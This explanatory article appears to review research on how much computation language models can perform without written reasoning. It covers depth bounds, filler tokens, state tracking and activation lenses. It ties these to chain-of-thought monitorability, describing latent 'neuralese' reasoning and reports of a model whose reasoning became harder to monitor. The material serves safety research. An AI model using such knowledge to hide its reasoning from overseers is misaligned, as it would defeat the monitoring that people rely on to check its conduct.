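- In the second hidden layer, each neuron multiplies four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products in two rounds of pairs (2), and replaces a negative result with zero (1), which makes 4.
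- The output multiplies four inputs by weights (1) and adds the products (2), which makes 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Multiplications within a layer happen in parallel, so they count once.

The same method gives much larger bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. For the 1B model (1 billion parameters), the bound is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the sequence, or 4,490 at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens. For the 27B model, it is $11322 + 20\log_2 T$, or 11,662 at 131,072 tokens. The logarithm comes from attention, which sums over the positions. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations to the 1B model's bound and 20 to the 27B model's.

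Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so each layer accounts for roughly 170 of the 4,490 operations. Much of that is adding up long lists of products, so the total doesn't mean the model can take 4,490 steps of reasoning.

The figures are also only upper bounds. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so the researchers present one circuit and count its depth. Their automatic calculator, which takes seconds instead of hours, gives 5,728 for the same 1B model because it misses some simplifications. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gets 1,954 for that model by allowing more powerful gates.

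The bound limits how long an unwritten computation can be, but it doesn't show that a model performs one of that length. Gemma 3 1B would have the same bound if all its weights were zero, because the bound is calculated from the architecture alone, yet it would compute nothing useful. A trained model might use most of its depth to recall facts and choose words.

### Architectures that carry more than text

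The contrast between architectures is more informative than the exact figures. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the length of the activation vectors, and $T$ is the number of tokens. Most rows come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and the row on looping comes from Sheffield and colleagues.

| Architecture | What passes from one step to the next | How opaque serial depth grows |
| --- | --- | --- |
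| Transformer with written reasoning | Tokens, back to the bottom layer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Looped transformer | Activations, through the same layers $k$ times per token | $k$ times one pass |
| General recurrent network | A hidden state, from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Continuous latent reasoning | Activations, back to the bottom layer for $T_{\text{cot}}$ steps | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
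| Persistent opaque memory | Stored vectors that later runs read and rewrite | No limit from $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

Continuous latent reasoning replaces the written chain-of-thought with vectors. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds the vector from its top layer back in as the next input, without choosing a token. A model the size of Gemma 3 1B that took 1,000 such steps would have a bound of about 4.5 million. Other designs stay closer to words. Some feed in a mixture of several tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities, and "abstract chain-of-thought" trains a model to reason in new tokens that have no meaning in any human language. Sheffield and colleagues count all of these as opaque at every step.

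Recurrence by itself adds less than the table suggests, at least in the designs now in use. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba and DeltaNet models, which normally update their state token by token, have equivalent circuits that are only moderately deeper than a transformer's. As with the cups, consecutive steps can be combined. Two DeltaNet updates in a row amount to one update of the same form (a multiplication followed by an addition), so a circuit can merge them in pairs. This doesn't work for a recurrent network with more complicated updates.

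### What counts as readable

Any figure for opaque serial depth depends on which points one marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that choice to the user and suggest two tests: whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears there, and whether training pushed it towards human language. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turn the second idea into a fixed rule. Their measure, NLS depth, treats an output as readable under three conditions:

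1. The model learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, which can include code and images as well as prose.
2. Almost every token it can contain got its meaning from that training.
3. Nobody has modified the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data, such as another model's activations.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't break these conditions, even if it makes the reasoning illegible. A model whose chain-of-thought has become gibberish therefore has the same NLS depth as one that writes clear English. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a figure that a company can calculate before it trains a model. NLS depth therefore measures how much reasoning could happen outside the text, but not whether anyone can follow the text.

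Each gate in these circuits can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have at most $10^{26}$ gates. So one gate can multiply two activations by fixed weights, add the products and apply the nonlinearity. In Gemma 3 1B, the 22 layers that attend only to the last 512 tokens each have a depth of 73, and the 4 layers that attend to the whole text each have a depth of 79. Choosing the output token adds 32, for a total depth of 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

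No open-weight chain-of-thought model has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly across open-weight models, roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters per token. Standard scaling rules increase active parameters with the square root of training compute, so depth would grow as the eighth root of compute. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow by a factor of $5^{1/8} \approx 1.22$ a year, doubling every three to four years.

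Two recent models are much deeper per layer than the rest. Kimi-K3 uses a form of DeltaNet, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two repetitive normalisations in each of its 61 layers, and each adds about 100 to the depth, or about 12,200 in total. Each normalisation works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can hardly contain hidden reasoning despite its long chain of operations. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their measure.

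Looping became a public issue in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its GPT-6 Astra model with a new architecture that could make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The reports called the technique "recurrent depth", another name for looping. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if the reports were true. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company was committed to keeping chain-of-thought interpretable. Pachocki also said that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

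Astra's chain-of-thought is harder to monitor than its predecessors'. Sheffield and colleagues think extra depth may have contributed, since Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models even if Pachocki's statement is accurate. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, concludes that nothing ties the decline in monitorability to looping, and that Astra's reasoning is shorter because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. A two- or threefold increase in depth is still far smaller than the 1,000-fold increase that 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would bring.

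### What models solve without writing

The other way to measure how much reasoning fits between tokens is to forbid written reasoning and test what models can still do. On chained arithmetic, they can manage only a few operations. *preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, was right half the time on problems with about 5.2 operations. GPT-5.2 reached the same accuracy at about 3.8 operations, and GPT-4.1 at about 3.1.

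Word problems and competition problems are harder to measure in steps, so researchers use a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for problems that a model solves half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon on mathematics at 3.5 minutes and found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. The human times are Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a typical participant in AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, would take.

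*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the benchmark's tasks are too short for Astra. The estimate is only roughly comparable with the figure for Opus 4.5, but it seems to be well above the 7 minutes or so expected from the earlier trend.

A horizon that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year, far faster than the 1.22-fold yearly growth in depth that Sheffield and colleagues project. If closed models have deepened at roughly the same rate as open ones, most of the improvement must come from something other than depth. Models may store more facts and shortcuts, do more in parallel, or waste fewer layers, so a longer horizon doesn't imply a longer chain of unwritten steps.

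### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are tokens with no useful content, such as a row of dots, between a problem and its answer. In a 2022 experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, models that printed dots did no better than models that answered directly. Newer models often benefit from filler. Greenblatt gave models 907 fairly easy competition problems and made them answer immediately (*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, 2025). Opus 4.5 solved 45% without filler and 51% when the prompt also contained the numbers from 1 to 300. Dots, lorem ipsum and repeating the problem worked about as well.

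On generated arithmetic with five to seven operations, the effect varied a lot between models:

| Model | No filler | Counting to 100 | Problem given ten times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |

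The differences for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could be due to chance. Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, was the earliest model Greenblatt found to benefit measurably. Repeating the problem probably has its own advantage, because the model can use the whole problem when processing even the first words of the second copy.

Accuracy rises fairly smoothly as the filler gets longer, up to a point, which suggests that filler gives the model extra computation. Filler may also change how the model reads the prompt, perhaps as a sign that it should answer carefully, but that explanation fits the smooth rise less well. Very long filler often lowers accuracy. When Opus 4.5 had to read filler that ran up to 1,000 before answering, its score on the arithmetic problems fell back to 55.5%.

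Filler tokens add parallel computation. Each one gets its own column in the grid of positions and layers, so the model can work on more parts of the problem at once. In the example with eight swaps, separate filler positions could merge separate pairs. But the experimenter chose the filler before the model ran, so it cannot carry a top layer's output back to the bottom layer. Every path from the problem to the answer still passes through the same 24 layers, and sixteen swaps still need a fourth round. In circuit terms, a polynomial amount of filler adds gates but no depth, so the problems that a transformer can solve stay within TC⁰.

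Tokens the model chooses are different because each choice can depend on what the model has just computed. With 12,000 tokens for reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same competition problems.

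## How models track a state that changes

The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can carry out without writing out intermediate steps, but within that limit it could track a ball through a series of swaps in several ways. It could update the ball's position after every swap, combine the swaps first and then apply the result to the ball, or wait to process the swaps until it reaches a question about the ball. These methods produce different patterns of activations, so experimenters can tell them apart by probing and patching.

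### The board inside an Othello model

An early and influential experiment used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips every opposing disc that it traps in a line between two of the mover's own, so a disc's colour can change long after it is placed. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games. Each game was given only as a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, with no description of the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out every training game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

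Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. At the best layer, a nonlinear probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, then let the forward pass continue. They compared the model's top predictions with the moves legal on the edited board and found 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach. They had to repeat the edit in several consecutive layers, because the unedited activations otherwise restored part of the original board.

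Linear probes failed in this experiment, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that they failed because they used the wrong labels. The model predicts moves for both players, and it encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe read up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black and white. Adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer could then flip a disc in the model's representation of the board as effectively as the earlier, more complicated edits.

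The network seems to compute each board directly from the whole list of moves so far, rather than by updating the previous board. Some attention heads gather only the current player's earlier moves, and others gather only the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take as many layers as there are moves, and a game can last 60 moves.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the later research as finding that the model first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

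The model can't rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. From about the thirtieth move on, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these endgames, which suggests that the model runs a shortcut and the board computation side by side.

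### Merging swaps in a tree

Othello's complicated rules make it hard to tell exactly how the network computes the board from the moves. Rearrangements of a few objects are easier to analyse. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) generated a million lists of 100 rearrangements of either three or five objects. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the arrangement after each one in a single forward pass. Each model learned one of two algorithms.

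The first is the associative algorithm, which merges neighbouring entries in a tree, as in the earlier example with eight swaps. For the three cups, it starts with one swap at each token. In the first round, each token merges its swap with the previous token's. In the second, each token merges its result with the result from two tokens back.

| Token | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
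| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First swap | (1,2) | (1,2) | (1,2) |
| Second swap | (2,3) | Swaps 1 and 2: 1→3, 2→1, 3→2 | No change |
| Third swap | (1,3) | Swaps 2 and 3: 1→3, 2→1, 3→2 | Swaps 1 to 3: 1→1, 2→3, 3→2 |

The two results in the middle column are the same by coincidence. The ball starts at position 2, so it ends at position 3. Each round doubles the number of entries a token can cover, so seven rounds are enough for a list of 100.

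In this algorithm, the model computes the final answer at the third token by combining the first swap with the merged pair of swaps 2 and 3. This calculation doesn't use the ball's position after the second swap. The second token still encodes that position because the model has to give the arrangement there too.

The second algorithm, which Li and colleagues call parity-associative, first determines whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Three cups have six possible arrangements. An even number of swaps produces the original order or one of two rotations, while an odd number has the same effect as a single swap. After three swaps, only (1,2), (2,3) and (1,3) remain possible. This rules out half of the arrangements, but the ball could still be in any position, since those swaps would leave it at 1, 3 and 2 respectively. A tree-like computation then identifies (2,3), which puts the ball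 at 3. With five objects, parity leaves 60 of the 120 arrangements.

The probes support this account. In both kinds of model, the share of arrangements that a linear probe could read rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as expected from the doubling. The share would have risen linearly if the models had updated the arrangement one entry at a time. In the parity-associative models, a probe could read the parity at a much earlier layer than the full arrangement. The associative models encoded parity linearly only in the last layer or not at all.

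For the patching test, Li and colleagues changed the first entry of a list, ran the model on the altered list, and restored the original activations in one layer for every token up to some cut-off. Deeper layers needed a later cut-off to bring back the original answer, because information about the first entry had moved to later tokens. The distance it had moved grew exponentially with depth. In the parity-associative models, patching a range of middle layers also restored everything about the original answer except its parity.

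None of the models showed signs of updating the arrangement step by step, and none used the fixed-depth shortcut that exists for three objects. Li and colleagues caution that although each algorithm would produce these patterns, a similar computation might produce them too.

Which algorithm a model learns depends partly on chance, and can depend on just the order of the training examples. About half of the GPT-2 models learned each algorithm. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one if they started from scratch. First training a model to predict parity made it more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm. Both kinds of model worked almost perfectly on lists up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, though the associative models usually handled longer lists before failing.

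### Storing addresses for later

Models that have trained only on ordinary text and instructions have had no such practice with swaps. When they read a story, they first have to solve a more basic problem, called binding, which is to associate each person or container with the right facts. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B does this in short stories about two characters. Suppose Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and a question asks what Carla believes her container holds. The model gets to "coffee" in four stages:

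1. The tokens for each character and container acquire an ordering ID, which marks them as the first or second of their kind (layers 20–34).
2. The token for each drink collects the IDs of its character and container, and its own ID as the first or second drink (layers 33–38).
3. The question supplies the IDs of Carla and her container. At the final token, attention matches them with the IDs stored at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
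4. Attention then uses "second drink" to find the word itself and copies "coffee" to the final token (layers 52–56).

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback, which resembles a program following a pointer to an address in memory. In this example, the first lookback retrieves a position in the story, and the second retrieves the word.

To test this, they ran another story with the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, in which the answer was "tea". They then copied the activations at its final token into the original run. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", as one would expect if the activations already held that word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which was not the answer to either question. The activations carried over "first drink" from the other story, and the first drink in the original story was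 beer. This is strong evidence, because merely damaging the model or copying an answer would not produce "beer".

Such a system makes sense for a model that reads the story before the question, because it can't work out every possible answer in advance but can label the facts so that attention can retrieve them later. Prakash and colleagues also found lookbacks in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. When the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, a further lookback seems to bring her information into the answer about his beliefs, although the experiments don't show exactly what it retrieves.

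Retrieval by position becomes unreliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In one example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. The researchers patched in the final token's activations from a second list, where the question was about Ann, she came second, and she loved pie. Three answers are possible, depending on what the patch carries:

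- "Jam", if it carries a position, because jam comes second in the original list.
- "Ale", if it carries Ann's name, because she loves ale in the original list.
- "Pie", if it carries a direct pointer to the answer.

All three mechanisms contributed. With a list of twenty groups of words, position determined Gemma-2-2B's answers for groups at the beginning and end but only about 20% of its answers for those in the middle, where its errors tended to be neighbouring entries. A simple model combining the three mechanisms matched the language models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

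### Seven boxes

A lookback is enough when facts stay the same. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when facts change, using a puzzle with seven boxes. The prompt first lists what each box contains, such as a peach in Box 1 and a jar and a clock in Box 2. It then describes operations that add, remove or move items, such as putting a watch into Box 1, removing the jar from Box 2, and moving the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the peach, the watch and the apple. The researchers studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

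They trained probes on the final word, "the". One set predicted which of the seven boxes held each object, or that none did. Another set predicted only whether each object was in the box the question asked about. The researchers scored the probes on objects that the prompt mentioned, since the rest are trivially absent. In CodeLlama, the first set's accuracy stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the second set's reached nearly 0.9 (chance is about 0.5). Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. The 0.9 slightly overstates how well the probe worked, because it missed 37% of the objects that were in the box, and 43% of those it placed there were wrong.

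By the final word, however, the question has already named a box, and the other six are irrelevant to the answer. A running record might exist earlier in the prompt, so Tang and colleagues also probed the box number at the end of each operation. The CodeLlama probe found only 29% of the objects in the box at that point, and only 13% of the objects it predicted were actually in it. But they ran this test only on the last layer, where the activations mainly serve to predict the next word, so they could have missed a running record in the middle layers.

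Tang and colleagues also checked whether the models process the operations in order at the final token, one layer after another. If they did, the queried box's earlier contents would be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Both were most readable in about the same layers, so the researchers conclude that the models gather the relevant facts in parallel once they reach the question.

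### How the models add and remove objects

The researchers identified four groups of attention heads in CodeLlama that handle the operation of adding an object. Suppose the prompt puts a watch into Box 1 and then asks about Box 1. At the first "1", heads in early layers collect the position of the watch. At the "1" in the question, heads in middle layers attend to the earlier "1" and pick up that position. Other heads carry it to the final word. Heads in later layers then attend to the watch and raise its score. This is a lookback. The model retrieves the boxes' initial contents in much the same way. The circuits for added objects and initial contents share many heads in the last two stages but few in the first two.

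When an object is removed from a box, the correct answer leaves it out. Tang and colleagues compared how highly the model ranked "jar" as a possible next word with and without the sentence that removes the jar. The sentence lowered the word's rank relative to the words for other objects. Surprisingly, it also lowered the rank, though less, when the jar had been in a box that the question didn't ask about.

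Probes found a "removed" tag at both the object's name and the box number in the sentence. Erasing the tag at the object's name made the model include the jar in its answer again, while erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model therefore doesn't use the tag at the box number, even though probes can read it. The tag it does use marks the jar as gone from every box.

This works in the original dataset because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three other situations, and tested each with 300 prompts. They then erased the tag in a single layer to see how many of the failures this would fix.

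| Situation | Failures, CodeLlama-13B | Failures, Llama-3.1-70B | Repaired (13B / 70B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hat is in Box 3, and the prompt removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% | 66% / 59% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the prompt removes one of them | 56% | 27% | 73% / 74% |
| The prompt removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% | 24% / 50% |

The first situation is debatable, since a person given an impossible instruction might also conclude that the hat is gone. The other two are clear errors, and predicting them from the model's internals is impressive. Erasing the tag helps least when the peach comes back, because the model must also work out which operation came last. Llama-3.1-70B almost never fails in that case, so it must account for the order using something more than a simple tag.

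CodeLlama is also a weak subject for this research because it correctly listed the contents of non-empty boxes in at most 29% of cases. The circuit experiments used prompts where its first word was right, so they describe how it succeeds. A model that tracked the boxes reliably might work differently.

### Accuracy as the changes add up

Llama-3.1-70B does much better on the box task when the prompt includes two solved examples. Even then, its accuracy falls from 91% after one operation on the queried box to 74% after two and 57% after seven.

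Swaps are harder to track. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) gave models descriptions of three people who repeatedly swap what they hold. One starts with an apple, one with a banana and one with nothing. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Each reported figure comes from only 50 cases.

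| Model | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 5 swaps | 9 swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 62% | 45% | 25% | 31% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 58% | 38% | 32% | 36% |

In a similar task, three people swap places and the question is who stands to the left or right of whom. GPT-4o answered at least 96% of these questions correctly for every number of swaps from one to ten.

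Llama 3 70B's training did not produce a solution that the architecture allows. The model fails after three swaps, which the limit on depth can't explain. It has 80 layers, and small Pythia models learned to handle lists of around 100 rearrangements, even with five objects.

Accuracy also depends on the number of possible states. Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-2 and other small models and found that tracking objects moved between boxes became harder with more boxes and more moves. They also gave the models transcripts of an abstract machine that switches between lettered states according to fixed but unstated rules. Predicting the next state was harder with more states but easier with longer transcripts, which showed more of the rules. Patching showed that information about the latest action often never reached the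 final token. The models seem to have improved on longer transcripts by copying earlier patterns, not by tracking the state better.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from what training rewards. Othello-GPT had to predict a legal move after every move, which usually requires knowing the state of most of the board. The permutation models had to give the full arrangement after every entry. In ordinary text, the word that follows "Remove the jar from Box 2" rarely depends on what is left in the box, so training does little to reward working out the contents at that point.

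*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) supports this explanation. It turns the shell game into transcripts of computer code that reveal the state only now and then. Transformers needed frequent reveals to learn the task, and they became less accurate as the reveals grew further apart. A version of DeltaNet, the recurrent design that updates a matrix at every token, learned it reliably. In one of its heads, the strength of the update, $\beta$, was consistently 2. With that value and the key $k = (1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, the part of the update that acts on the old state is

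$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which exchanges the first two entries and leaves the third alone. This is the swap (1,2), carried out directly on a running state.

It also matters whether an operation names the object it moves. "Put the watch into Box 1" names the watch, so the last sentence that mentions the watch gives its location, however many operations came before. In GPT-2 XL, the heads that Li, Raman and colleagues identified attend to the destination in that sentence. A swap of positions 1 and 2 doesn't mention the ball, so no single sentence gives its location. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is the main reason their models differ from the permutation models. If so, their description of the box task as fundamentally sequential is wrong, because a model could solve it perfectly by finding the last mention of every object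 at the same time.

A probe's result also depends on where it reads and how powerful it is. The Othello probes read the token of the latest move, where the model needs the board, while the probes for all seven boxes read a word where the model needs information about only one box. A powerful probe can overstate what a model tracks by doing the tracking itself, as Liu (2026) shows in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, using stories about people who carry objects between rooms. Probes that read Qwen2.5-7B's activations one sentence at a time gave the right location for an object 46% of the time. A decoder that carried information from one sentence to the next reached 98.1%. But the same decoder reached 98.5% when Liu gave it only the input vectors of each sentence, before the model's layers had processed them.

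The findings are fairly consistent once these differences are taken into account. Researchers did not find that any of these transformers computes a new state by updating the previous one. Othello-GPT also seems to assemble its board only when needed, but its task requires a board after every move. The box models assemble less, because answering a question about Box 1 requires only the state of Box 1. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and all are open except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which researchers could test only through their inputs and outputs.

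### Is a state assembled on demand a maintained one?

A model could track a changing state by updating it after each event, or by storing records of the events and computing the state when asked. Correct answers alone don't show which method it uses. The box models are closer to the second. Before the question arrives, their activations contain records of individual events, such as the position of a watch bound to a box number, or a tag on a jar. As far as the probes show, nothing combines these records into the current contents of a box at this stage. When the question arrives, the contents of the queried box become readable, and from then on the model has a state for that box.

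Keeping the swaps lets a model compute where the ball was after the second one, which it could not do if it had overwritten the ball's position each time.

The disadvantage is that each question requires a new computation, and two computations may give conflicting results. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue that understanding language requires maintaining a state, not just looking up earlier tokens. In one example, Fred takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash first treated this as a river bank and advised him on footwear, then replied that he would very likely find an ATM there. Mozer and colleagues attribute such reversals to how deep in the network a word's meaning is resolved. In Gemma 2 9B, the meaning "river bank" emerges only in deeper layers, so the shallower layers can't use it when they process later words.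 They acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often, and they propose recurrent architectures as a remedy.

One way to tell the two apart is to edit a single stored fact and ask several questions that depend on it. In Othello, changing one disc altered the whole set of legal moves consistently, as expected if the predictions share one board. For the boxes, the equivalent test would change the watch's stored location before any question, then ask where the watch is and what each box contains.

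## Intermediate results that are used but never written

Many questions that describe no changes still require an intermediate result. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, a person would identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. Researchers call this a two-hop question. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a model that uses this intermediate result has to hold it in its activations.

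As with the cups, a correct answer doesn't show that the model used an intermediate result, since texts about webs often mention eight legs and training could have linked the two directly. Tests of the answers alone also gave mixed results. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) note that models had struggled with two-hop questions when they could not write out their reasoning. They argue that because this skill is so basic, models that fundamentally lacked it would probably also need written reasoning for many complex AI agent tasks.

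### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In March 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published early evidence of an internal middle step. Its researchers drew attribution graphs, which show how strongly the features active on one prompt influence each other and the output. A feature is a direction in the activations that people can interpret, such as one that becomes active when a text concerns Texas. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes the graphs as an extension of the company's earlier work on features.

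The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the graph showed the model getting from Dallas to Texas, then combining "Texas" with "say a capital" to predict "Austin". The researchers checked such graphs by changing values inside the model. When they replaced the values representing "antonym" with those for "synonym" in the prompt "the opposite of small is", the model answered "little" instead of "large".

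Each graph describes only one prompt. Before drawing any, researchers have to train a large dictionary of features and work out what each feature means. A method that Anthropic published in July 2026 avoids this by taking its labels from the model's own vocabulary.

### Reading activations as words

The new method improves on an older one called the logit lens. After its last layer, a model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token. The logit lens does the same with the residual stream from an earlier layer:

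$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

*J-Space* explains that the logit lens shows which token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. The method assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer, which is roughly true near the final layer but not in earlier layers.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. To build the lens for layer $\ell$, the researchers:

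1. run the model on an ordinary text and choose a token position $t$;
2. calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream there would change the final layer's residual stream, both at $t$ and at every later position $t'$;
3. average the resulting matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts.

The result is one matrix per layer,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

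To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then convert it to token probabilities in the usual way:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this gives the same ranking of tokens as the logit lens.

Averaging across many texts separates an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect in one particular text. Including later positions also captures words like "spider", which is unlikely to come right after "the animal that spins webs" but could easily come up a sentence later. The J-lens therefore lists words that the activation makes the model more likely, on average, to say at some point.

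In one example, the middle step is Mars and the answer is red. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" from lower to higher layers. The logit lens also shows Mars and red in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it shows fragments such as "vah". (Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as a percentage of the way up.) Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. It shows "red" from layer 38 onwards, which hides the middle step.

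Each token has a J-lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that the lens associates with that token. The J-space is the set of all vectors formed by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Without a limit on the number, the J-space would include almost every possible activation, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The J-space is part of the residual stream, not a separate store like the key-value cache, and it accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations.

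### Does the method find only what it looks for?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, the consciousness researcher Erik Hoel (2026) objects that the J-lens measures how ready a model is to report something, so it is unsurprising that the contents of the J-space are reportable. Hoel also criticises how Gurnee and colleagues drew the workspace's boundaries. They place it between about layers 38 and 92, and exclude the layers above because the lens mostly shows the next token there. They acknowledge that they chose this upper boundary somewhat after the fact.

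The objection is weaker against the claim that the J-space holds intermediate results. Adding the "spider" vector should, by construction, make the model more likely to say "spider", but that doesn't imply it should change the number of legs the model gives. Hoel accepts that reportable information may be useful in multi-step reasoning.

The sharp boundaries between groups of layers may exist only in some models. Hoel cites an early analysis of open models that found no clear division into three groups. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request and repeated parts of it on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) reports four or five partly overlapping bands of layers. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt on a much smaller and older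 model. But a model can hold an intermediate result without sharp boundaries between layers, so experiments that change that result are more informative.

### Swapping the spider for an ant

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes the question about webs, the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To find out whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant". They put the J-lens vectors for the two words side by side in a matrix $V$ and calculated

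$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

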